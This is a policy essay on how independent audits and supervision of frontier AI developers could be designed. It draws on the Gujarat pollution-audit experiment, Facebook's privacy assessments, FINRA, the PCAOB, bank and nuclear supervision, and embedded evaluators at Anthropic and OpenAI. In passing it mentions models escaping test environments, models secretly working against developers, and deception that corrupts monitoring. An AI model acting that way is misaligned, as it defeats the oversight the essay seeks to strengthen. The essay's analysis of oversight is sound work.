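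Auditors should choose the criteria themselves and keep varying them. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should be able to define their own measures instead of only validating the company's approach, and to change the scope of an audit when problems turn up. They also want protection against gaming. Alder's auditor could draw 50 new attacks each quarter from a large private collection, so that Alder could raise its score only by making the filter better in general. Besides counting the replies to employees who objected to a release, the auditor could interview those employees.

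A company that may have to pay a fine should know in advance what it has to do, but the auditor can still vary the tests, as an examiner publishes the syllabus and keeps the questions secret. Alder would know that its filter had to block 95 per cent of attacks of a certain kind, but not which attacks the auditor would try. Because one quarter's attacks might be harder than the last, the auditor could secretly repeat ten of them each time to make the results comparable. Brundage and colleagues would also let companies correct factual errors in an audit without influencing its conclusions, which matters more when the auditor has this much discretion.

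Some checklists are useful even if companies learn to satisfy them. Gaming does the most damage when a criterion is a proxy for something else, as the 50 attacks are for all the attacks that criminals might try. If a checklist required that test environments be unable to reach the internet, a company that learned to pass that item every time would have made escapes like Anthropic's much less likely.

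Varying the tests works less well for anything the auditor never thinks to examine, because a company with limited staff will assign its employees to whatever the auditor is likely to check. It also requires an auditor who is willing to find failures, and a company that can choose its own auditor may choose one who sets easy tests.

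## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

A company that picks its own auditor doesn't have to bribe anyone to get an easy test. It can interview three firms, hire the one with the most "practical" methods, and keep it for as long as the reports are favourable. Five questions help to show whether an auditor is neutral or has reasons to please the company:

- Who appoints the auditor?
- Who pays, and does the amount depend on the result?
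- Who can dismiss the auditor?
- Who sets the scope, meaning what the auditor will examine?
- Who reviews the auditor's work?

An audit's scope is easy to overlook. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of an evaluator who agrees to examine very little, finds nothing wrong and issues a favourable report, which customers then take as approval of the whole system. She is also right that the White House accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them or what independence requires, though her firm sells such audits and would gain from rules that favoured accredited firms.

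Who chooses, pays and checks an auditor can affect what it reports. In an invented example, Alder pays the audit firm Cedar $10 million a year and would probably keep it for another four years. Cedar then discovers that Alder skipped its safety tests. If reporting this carries a 60 per cent chance of losing the contract, it costs Cedar $24 million on average. If keeping quiet carries a 10 per cent chance of being found out and losing $100 million in other business, it costs $10 million on average. This difference could lead even well-meaning partners at Cedar to persuade themselves that the breach was minor or outside the audit's scope.

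If somebody other than Alder chose the auditor and paid the fee, Cedar would lose nothing by reporting the breach. A reviewer could also repeat some of Cedar's work. If that raised the chance of discovery to 30 per cent, the expected cost of silence would be $30 million, and Cedar would report the breach even though Alder still hired it.

Auditors can also be biased against a company. In September 2026 Elon Musk proposed that developers test one another's models before release (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). A competitor would look hard for faults and understand what it found, but it would also profit from delaying its rival's release.

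### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The most direct evidence that it matters who chooses, pays and checks an auditor comes from an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 the state had required its more polluting factories to commission an environmental audit every year. The factory chose and paid the auditor, who measured its pollution and sent a report to the state's pollution control board. The board already certified the auditors and limited how many factories each could take on.

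Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to change the system for some factories and not others. Their sample was 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put 233 into a treatment group and left 240 to hire auditors as before. For the treatment group, over two years, they made four changes:

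- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool instead of payment from the factory.
- Staff from engineering colleges went back to some of the factories to repeat the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, reported readings clustered just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particulates, the soot and dust that come out of a chimney, but independent teams found that 59 per cent did.

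In the treatment group, factories no longer hired their auditors and someone might check the auditors' work. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Many of them were also auditing factories in the other group during the same months, and there they kept reporting readings just under the limit. So the difference can't have come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

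A separate survey at the end of the experiment found that factories in the treatment group also polluted less, by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much factories differ from one another). Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the board could close a factory or cut off its water and electricity. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide.

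The experiment introduced all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment might have had little effect without the repeat measurements, or the repeat measurements might have been enough on their own.

### What carries over to AI

An audit firm that wants next year's contract has the same reason to please an AI developer as to please a dye factory, in India or elsewhere. The result is also a reason for caution about relying on licences, since Gujarat's auditors were already licensed.

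Alder's case allows a rough estimate of what such an auditor would be worth. In the ordinary audits, auditors reported about one in eight violations. If Alder's auditor reported breaches at the same rate, and outsiders still discovered 40 per cent of them independently, the overall chance of discovery would be about 47 per cent. With the authority penalising three-quarters of discovered breaches, a $200 million fine would have an expected cost of $71 million. That is only $11 million more than with no auditor, and well short of the $130 million that Alder gains by skipping its tests. An honest auditor who raised the overall chance of discovery to 95 per cent would bring the expected cost to $143 million, which would be enough to deter Alder.

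Other parts of the experiment are harder to copy. Gujarat had hundreds of factories, so an auditor who upset one could still earn a living from the rest. But only six companies signed the White House accord. If three audit firms shared that work equally, each would depend on two clients, and a random draw would assign a firm to the same company about every third year.

A second team could also quickly repeat a chimney reading and compare the two numbers. Some AI audits could be checked this way, such as the attempts to get past Alder's monitor. But if an auditor concludes that Alder's managers properly considered a safety objection, a reviewer's disagreement wouldn't show that the auditor was biased. The model may also have changed by the time the reviewer arrives.

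Gujarat's government set the pollution limits and could punish a factory that exceeded them, whereas under the accord the company sets the standard and its own board receives the report. An honest auditor would still produce more accurate reports, but the experiment gives little reason to expect that they would change the company's behavior.

### Facebook's privacy assessor

A regulator can order an outside assessment and still leave most of the decisions about it with the company. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then letting others see it. The settlement, which became final in August 2012, required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years for twenty years. Facebook chose and paid the assessor, the accounting firm PwC, though the FTC had the right to approve the choice.

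In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, collected data through a personality quiz app on Facebook. About 270,000 people installed it, but Facebook then let apps collect data about users' friends too, so the app gathered data on up to 87 million people. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook learned of this from a newspaper report in December 2015, yet PwC's assessment for the two years to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. Most of the public heard about Cambridge Analytica in March 2018, from journalists and a former employee of the consultancy.

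PwC examined Facebook's controls largely as Facebook's managers described them. Kogan's app collected friends' data through access that Facebook gave to developers generally. The weakness was that Facebook trusted developers to follow its rules on what they did with the data afterwards, and the FTC later alleged that Facebook enforced those rules less strictly against developers who were valuable to it. An assessor could confirm that every listed control existed without noticing any of this. The way Facebook and the FTC defined PwC's job explains much of the failure. PwC may also have wanted to keep its client, but nobody has shown that it softened a finding.

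The $5 billion penalty of 2019 came with a new order, which a court approved in 2020 and which changed the assessor's job in several ways:

- The assessor must gather facts, take samples and run tests, and may not rely primarily on what Facebook's managers assert.
- Facebook may not mislead the assessor.
- The assessor reports every quarter to a committee of independent directors.
- The FTC can remove the assessor as well as approve the appointment.

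Facebook still pays the new assessor, but in 2023 the FTC said that it had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme serious enough to put the public at substantial risk. That suggests the new terms helped, though any assessor who took the job after a $5 billion penalty would probably have been more careful even without them.

### Five designs for AI

Proposals for AI auditing give different answers to the five questions. The table shows typical versions.

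| Design | Who appoints | Who pays | Who can dismiss | Who sets the scope | Who reviews the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor hired by the company | Company | Company | Company | Company and auditor, by contract | Often nobody |
| Licensed verifier | Company, from a licensed list | Company | Company; government can revoke the licence | Law, and a plan the government approves | Government |
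| Industry body | The body's board | A levy on the industry | The body's board | The body's rules, with government approval | A government agency |
| Supervisor of auditors | Company | Company | Company; supervisor can bar the auditor | Supervisor's standards and the contract | Supervisor |
| Government examiner | Government | Taxpayers or a levy | Government | Law and the agency | Courts and the legislature |

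#### Auditors hired by the company

The main attraction of letting companies hire their own auditors is speed. The accord's signatories can do it by the end of December 2026 without waiting for a legislature. A developer also knows which outsiders understand its systems and can be trusted with its secrets. Listed companies have paid their own financial auditors for generations, and investors rely on the results.

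But those financial auditors work under detailed rules and can be sued for negligence. The accord has nothing similar, and a developer can replace an auditor it finds too strict. Even a respected organisation is in a weak position if it depends on the company's goodwill, as METR did when it investigated at OpenAI by invitation in 2026.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The first requires a state agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations", which assess the risks of AI systems. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these organisations may accept payment at market rates from the company they assess, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result.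 The text doesn't require developers to hire one, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary.

The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars anyone who isn't on it from auditing compliance with state law. Under its independence rules, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, or take on an audit if they have an interest likely to impair their judgment. Earlier versions of the bill also barred auditors from joining the company for twelve months after the audit. Legislators removed that rule, so an auditor can now apply for a job at a company within days of giving it a favourable report.

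Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association for software companies, opposed both bills because they would add California rules to national and international standards that are still developing. OpenAI supported the bills. Both organizations have a commercial interest, since the association's members might have to pay for audits and OpenAI would choose and pay its own verifier.

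#### Licensed verifiers

A stricter version of the same idea would require the largest developers to hire a government-licensed verifier. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to the scholar Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets", in which governments set the outcomes and private regulators compete to achieve them. Supporters argue that private verifiers are closer to the technology than officials and can update their methods faster than a legislature can amend a law.

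The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have made a federal centre for AI standards responsible for the licensing, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Two Republicans introduced its successor, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, with a Democrat, Lori Trahan, among the cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in committee. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI backs it.

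The bill would require two kinds of audit. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. Those with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would also need a licensed verifier to judge continuously whether their framework and practices are good enough.

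The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) addresses some of the five questions well. For the yearly audit, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. At least every six months, a licensed verifier must send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate over a draft that the government never sees. If the verifier learns that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must report that within seven days. The government can order a fresh assessment to reproduce the findings, much as the engineering colleges repeated the readings in Gujarat. It must revoke the verifier's licence if models the verifier approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

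Under that last rule, Cedar could lose its whole business by keeping quiet, so it would have a reason to speak up. But Alder would still choose its own verifier, and the bill itself doesn't stop Alder from replacing Cedar after a harsh report. The government could forbid this when it writes the detailed regulations. It might hesitate to revoke a licence, though, if only two or three firms could do the work.

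The standard gives a verifier a lot of discretion. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains that a developer has done enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest experts could disagree widely about that, so a verifier who wants to keep a client can easily settle on the answer the client prefers.

The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they were guilty of wilful misconduct. Few firms would accept the work if a single mistake could bankrupt them, but this protection means that a verifier whose carelessness contributed to a catastrophe could lose its licence without owing damages. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would allow limited protection only while the government is examining the same things itself,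 and would end it once the public depends mainly on the verifiers' work.

If the bill passed, it could reduce protection in some places, because it would prevent states from imposing their own duties on frontier developers in matters such as outside audits. The sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind the bill is aimed at. However, Illinois's audits are annual and don't start until 2028.

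AI Frontiers instead proposes to remedy the conflict of interest by making developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that approved a careless company would have to pay for its accidents, so it would have a reason to look closely. This should work well for accidents that insurers can afford to cover. But an insurer can't lose more than it has, so it has little reason to distinguish between a disaster that would bankrupt it and one ten times worse.

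#### An industry body modelled on FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and the industry funds it. Google proposed a similar body for AI in June 2026, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, argued for one in an essay in July. Days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a version that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop (Thomas 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). By mid-September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body of their own. All three would be members of the organisation that oversaw them, which is a reason to be cautious about their enthusiasm.

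Thomas, who favours the model, thinks its great advantage is that such a body could hire the right people. He estimates that a good AI engineer earns about $1 million a year. Congress doesn't let civil servants earn that much, but an industry levy could cover it. He also expects members to want their competitors watched. For example, Alder would benefit if the body caught Birch skipping its tests.

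Thomas tries to limit the industry's influence. FINRA's board has twelve public members and ten from the industry, and he would give independent members a majority of two or three. The money would come from a charge on companies that provide computing power, so no single developer could threaten to withhold funding. A government agency would approve the rules and could write its own if the body failed to act.

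To join the board, an independent candidate would need the support of a majority of the industry's members and a majority of the existing independent members. Thomas wants people whom the industry respects, but this rule works against the rest of the design because it would let the companies block anyone they expected to be strict.

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) compares industry funding to the credit-rating system, in which banks paid agencies to rate the securities they were selling. Many of the highest ratings proved worthless in the 2008 financial crisis. The paper proposes letting AI companies pay for shared testing tools but not for deciding what counts as safe. Public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations, and a single multi-year agreement would cover both funding and access to models, so that a company couldn't quietly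 withdraw either.

FINRA also oversees more than 3,000 firms, most of them too small to have much influence over it. An AI body might have only six influential members, so two that agreed to resist a rule would make up a third of them.

#### A supervisor of auditors

Another approach lets the company hire its auditor but appoints somebody to oversee the auditor's work. The United States did this for accounting after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. In 2002 Congress restricted such side work, moved the job of hiring the auditor from managers to independent directors, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB inspects auditors' files and can fine a firm or ban it from auditing listed companies.

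Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit organisation whose standards would need government approval. They also recommend standard contract terms to keep companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the AI industry. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies. Several co-authors work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI, and would benefit from a larger market for audits, though a strict supervisor would also make their work harder.

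A supervisor can be fairly small because it only has to repeat a sample of the work, and the prospect of a check should influence all of it. Raising Cedar's chance of discovery from 10 to 30 per cent had this effect. But in accounting, the PCAOB's inspectors found in 2023 that in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors often choose risky audits, so the average audit is probably better than this. Still, after twenty years of inspections, auditors who knew their files might be checked often fell short.

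Supervising AI auditors would be harder than supervising financial auditors, because accountants agree on what a proper audit involves. A supervisor of AI auditors would have to work out what a proper audit is while judging whether the auditors had done one.

#### Government examiners

A government examiner has no contract with Alder to lose by writing a harsh report. ARI would therefore have officials examine every major developer from the start, with a standing team for each, like those the Federal Reserve keeps for the largest banks. Private verifiers would come in later, and only for kinds of risk where the government had certified that enough capable firms existed. Officials would always do some of the examinations themselves and decide whether a developer's framework was good enough.

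Other industries offer some support for this. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine American auditing regimes and found that public bodies did more of the auditing where the possible harm was great, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and checking was expensive. In aviation, for example, officials are heavily involved at every stage, while private auditors do most of the security checks on radio equipment. The paper concludes that public bodies should be directly involved in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, and that private firms could check governance and security under public oversight. It shows who does the auditing in each industry but not who does it best, so some of these industries may be using the wrong auditors.

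The usual objection is that governments don't have the expertise. Thomas thinks Congress could in theory allow special salaries and faster procedures for a regulator, but notes that it has never given one the full set of powers that industry bodies have. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large country might need hundreds of staff. If 300 of them earned $1 million each, the bill would be $300 million a year, or one per cent of the $30 billion that OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise in September 2026. The obstacle is the law on what officials may earn, since a levy could easily cover the bill.

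ARI suggests hiring through a national laboratory, which can pay more than an ordinary government department. The British government's AI Security Institute has recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Private auditors face a similar shortage of experts. Nguyen and colleagues observe that the people who can properly test these systems increasingly work for the companies that build them, and ARI says there is no healthy market in verifiers yet. The shortage is therefore a reason to expect slow progress under any design, and only partly a reason to prefer private auditors.

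Political influence may be a more serious problem. Thomas notes that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. The White House may therefore be able to influence an examiner even if Alder cannot. When Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, then lifted them after informal negotiations. An official with that much discretion could favour the president's donors or punish his critics.

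Discretion can also make examiners more effective. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes another experiment in Gujarat by the four economists who studied its auditors. The experiment more than doubled official inspections at some factories, mostly by adding visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly, largely because inspectors had already been using their own judgment to visit the worst polluters. An examiner who could follow up suspicions about an AI company would probably find more than one who kept to a fixed timetable.

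#### Assigning the auditor

ARI's plan for a mature market comes closest to what worked in Gujarat. For each kind of risk, the developer would choose one licensed verifier and the government would assign another. Developers would pay the verifiers through a fund run by the regulator. No verifier could earn more than a set share of its income from one developer, and verifiers would have to rotate. If the two verifiers' reports differed markedly, a further review would follow.

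Comparing the two reports would be useful in itself. If verifiers chosen by developers kept reporting fewer problems than those assigned by the government, the public would have the kind of evidence about AI that the researchers collected in Gujarat.

Congress could do some of this sooner by amending the FRONTIER Act so that the Commerce Department assigned the verifier and collected the fee. Developers would lose the right to choose a verifier they trusted, and might reasonably ask to reject one with ties to a competitor. Letting each developer reject one candidate a year, with written reasons, would meet that concern without giving the developer control of the appointment. But the arrangement needs more verifiers than the three that exist today, because one rejection would remove a third of the candidates.

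## Periodic audits and continuous supervision

Even an auditor whom the company can't choose, pay or dismiss may miss a breach that begins and ends between two visits. The White House accord doesn't rule this out, because none of the deadlines that Stan lists requires an auditor to return after the first visit.

### From a single report to a permanent team

The least demanding arrangement is a single examination that ends in a report, which is how outsiders have usually tested models before release. Scheduled audits repeat the examination at fixed intervals, as Illinois will require every year from 2028. A company can also agree to a review whenever something important happens, such as a new training run, a release or an accident. With an automated feed, the company's systems send the auditor data continuously, and software flags anything unusual. FINRA looks for market manipulation this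 way, by running algorithms over reports of every trade on the American securities markets. The most demanding arrangement permanently assigns a team to one company, and the team can ask about anything at any time.

Brundage and colleagues would combine several of these, matching each to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and review training runs, releases and incidents as they happened. Software would monitor anything that can change overnight, such as a model's settings and behaviour. Reviews tied only to releases would come too late for some dangers. Apollo Research points out that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

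Automated feeds are cheap and run continuously, but they work only on data in a standard format. Software can compare a million network connections with Alder's approved list in minutes, but it won't detect that managers have stopped inviting the safety team to meetings.

### How frequency changes the chance of detection

Suppose Alder switches off its network monitor for 30 days because the monitor is slowing down a training run. Its auditor can see only whether the monitor is running on the day of the visit. If the auditor comes once a year on a random day, the chance of catching the breach is 30/365, or about 8 per cent. With one random visit every quarter, the chance is 30/91, or 33 per cent.

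In general, one random check in every period of T days catches a breach lasting d days with probability d/T. (This holds for a breach that falls within a single period. If it runs across two, the chance is slightly lower.)

| One random check every | Checks a year | Chance of catching a 3-day breach | Chance of catching a 30-day breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1 | 1% | 8% |
| Quarter | 4 | 3% | 33% |
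| Week | 52 | 43% | 100% |
| Day | 365 | 100% | 100% |

The visits also have to be unpredictable, or Alder can simply switch the monitor off between them.

If Alder keeps each log entry for r days, the auditor can discover a breach up to r days after it ended, which raises the chance of detection to (d + r)/T, capped at 100 per cent. With a 90-day log, a yearly visit catches the 30-day breach with probability 120/365, or 33 per cent, the same as quarterly visits without a log. With a log covering the whole year, one visit is enough to find every breach that the log shows.

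But Alder may have stopped the log when it stopped the monitor, or later deleted the entries that showed the breach. If there is a 40 per cent chance that the log is missing or false, an auditor who visits once a year will catch the breach at most 60 per cent of the time, unless they spot the tampering.

Even with a perfect log, an auditor who visits yearly finds the breach six or seven months late on average. That is soon enough to fine Alder, so good records can replace frequent visits if the aim is to deter breaches. It is too late to stop the training run or catch a model that escaped while the monitor was off, so preventing harm requires continuous supervision.

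### Four levels of assurance

How much an auditor can conclude depends on access as well as time. Brundage and colleagues combine the two in their four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the audit should catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | The model, through the interface that software developers use, and some private information about it | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any deliberate concealment; models that nobody mentioned |
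| 2. Moderate | Months | Samples of logs, records of computing use and decisions, interviews across the company | Carelessness; favourable results picked out from worse ones | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; long-running concealment |
| 3. High | Several years | The inner workings of every model, any decision, and safety-related internal messages as staff send them | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
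| 4. Very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering, checks on the chips, several independent teams, inspections at short notice | Even fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

In January 2026, the researchers thought auditors could already work at level 1 and could reach level 2 by the middle of the year. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and higher levels several million dollars a year, but they call these figures very uncertain.

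An auditor who is always present and can read internal messages would be working at level 3, so the proposal wasn't fully feasible at the start of 2026. Alder could give Cedar's staff desks and chat accounts right away. It is much harder to confirm that Alder used none of its chips for an undisclosed training run, because that requires a reliable account of all the company's computing. If Cedar has to take Alder's word for what is running, it can provide only moderate assurance, even if its staff are in the building all year.

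The researchers also want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true. Suppose Cedar reports in March that Alder's monitor blocks 95 per cent of forbidden connections. The report lists what this figure depends on: the version of the monitor, the models it covers and the servers they use. In April, Alder moves its newest model to servers that the monitor doesn't cover. The finding lapses that day, and nobody has to prove that Alder did anything wrong. Under an ordinary annual audit, Alder could have kept citing the 95 per cent figure until the following March.

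It is hard to decide which changes should invalidate a finding. AI companies adjust their systems so often that a strict rule would leave hardly any finding valid, while a loose one would let dangerous changes through. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that experts haven't agreed on a threshold. Cedar and Alder could sort the common changes in advance, so that a new layout for the chat window would leave the finding in place, but a new model would suspend it until the monitor had passed new tests. The lapse must also have consequences for Alder, because if it can release models without a valid finding, it has little reason to invite Cedar back.

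### How officials supervise banks and nuclear plants

American officials watch individual companies most closely in banking and nuclear power. In 2014, the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. These teams spend most of their time reading reports from the bank, some of which arrive daily. They also meet regularly with its staff, from directors to specialists, and ask, for example, how a manager became comfortable with a decision. Every year, the supervisors plan which subjects to examine in depth.

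Bank supervisors can demand almost any document, and rules on bankers' messages help keep business conversations available to them. They can tell a bank to fix a weakness long before the bank breaks a specific law, and can restrict its business if it fails to do so. They can do this without working at the bank. British supervisors mostly work from their own offices, although the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another American bank regulator, has tended to base staff permanently at large banks.

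Inspectors need to see more of a nuclear plant in person. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has normally stationed at least two resident inspectors at each American plant, in an office the owner must provide for free. On an ordinary day they visit the control room, read the logs, attend a planning meeting and walk through the plant to watch repairs or tests. Federal rules give them the same immediate access as regular employees and forbid the plant's staff to warn one another that an inspector is coming. The inspectors report problems to a regional office, and the NRC can fine the owner or order the plant to shut down.

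Some evidence suggests that close supervision of banks works. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, economists at the New York Fed, compared similar banks that received different amounts of attention from supervisors. Supervisors pay most attention to the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, so a medium-sized bank gets more attention in a district of small banks than in a district of large ones. The banks that got more attention made less risky loans, had steadier earnings and grew no more slowly. The economists work for a supervisor, and their results concern ordinary risks more than rare disasters. Supervisors had also noticed many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses before it failed in 2023.

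### The case for supervising AI developers

Banks and nuclear plants are hard for outsiders to understand, their safety can deteriorate quickly, and an accident can do enough damage to justify paying people to watch them all year. There are also few enough of them to make this affordable. All of this seems true of frontier AI developers too, which is an argument for supervising them in the same way. Permanent staff would also be harder to game than a fixed checklist, because they can ask to see anything that looks odd.

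Nuclear engineers have an agreed way to estimate the chance of reactor core damage, and banks have standard measures of risk, but nobody has a comparable measure for an AI model. The lack of one makes detailed rules premature, which favours supervisors who can use their judgment, but it also means those supervisors may not know when to intervene.

Wills partly answers this by proposing that supervisors start gently. The law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Officials would first collect regular reports, sit in on meetings and spread good safety practices among developers. If they later found serious risks, they could go as far as revoking a licence. Officials could also learn of new capabilities while the models were still used only inside the company.

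Leicht instead wants a few people from outside organisations inside each company. They would watch the company as a whole, because many dangers come from decisions about how to set up a training run, long before there is a product to test. He thinks these organisations understand the culture of AI companies and already have the trust of their safety teams, whereas staff would stop posting in an internal chat channel if government officials joined it. The organisations could also work for whichever part of the government ended up in charge of AI.

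His point about trust is good, but trust also has a downside. Staff may speak freely because they expect evaluators to be understanding.

### The first embedded evaluators

AI companies began a voluntary version of this in the autumn of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) pledged permanent access for outside evaluators, who would check whether a company was following its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. He cited bank supervisors as a precedent. Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work, and that Anthropic was also using SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's team has six members and that Anthropic provides their equipment and workspace.

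*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison with banking because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. The second objection is more serious. More staff would help METR find problems, but Anthropic could still dismiss METR when it found one, which a bank can't do to its supervisors.

METR published its first results on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for models that speed up AI research. So the evaluators were willing to disagree with Anthropic in public, though on a point that did not change its main conclusion.

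Outsiders can't easily judge who was right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic was concerned, reasonably, that the information could help other developers go faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely and describe what was missing, but readers still have to trust its reading of evidence that, by METR's own account, often had several plausible interpretations.

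OpenAI's arrangement is more limited. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

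Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo is allowed to say so. The rule prevents evaluators from publishing rumors, but it also limits the value of talking to employees, which is one of the main advantages of working on site.

A four-month project with a fixed list of questions is closer to a thorough periodic audit than to continuous supervision. If OpenAI switched off a safeguard in the fifth month, Apollo's staff would no longer be there to see it. OpenAI calls these assessments a first phase, so it may extend them.

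More than a hundred people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter calls for evaluators to have the same access as senior staff who do similar work, private conversations with employees, and direct contact with the board. It also calls for protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report. Anthropic and OpenAI have each met some of these conditions, but evaluators are only partly protected from retaliation as long as a company can end the arrangement.

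### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing the reactor at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held in the high-pressure coolant. Leaking coolant, which contains boric acid, had eaten through more than six inches of steel over several years, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had resident inspectors stationed at the plant throughout that time.

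The inspectors had seen signs of the leak. Rust and boric acid clogged the filters on some radiation monitors so quickly that staff had to change them every day or two instead of once a month. In 2000, an inspector read a company report about boric acid on the lid but did not follow up. Small leaks were common at plants of this kind, the NRC considered Davis-Besse well run, and nobody could look closely at the lid while the reactor was operating.

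The detection formula holds only if an auditor who is present during a breach recognises it. At Davis-Besse an inspector was almost certain to be present but unlikely to realise what the rust meant, so more days on site would not have helped. The NRC needed a rule requiring inspection of the lid's bare metal whenever the reactor was shut down, and it introduced one in 2003.

The plant's owner and NRC headquarters made the failure worse. The owner later admitted that employees had given the NRC false information about the lid. In late 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of the year, but the agency let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had done so largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. The people who made that decision worked at headquarters, so an overseer can be too lenient with a company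 even without working on site.

### Carmen Segarra's recordings

Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in October 2011 as an examiner on its team at Goldman Sachs, and secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations. She concluded that Goldman had no proper company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed, and she refused to change her finding. The New York Fed dismissed her after seven months. The news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* made the recordings public in 2014.

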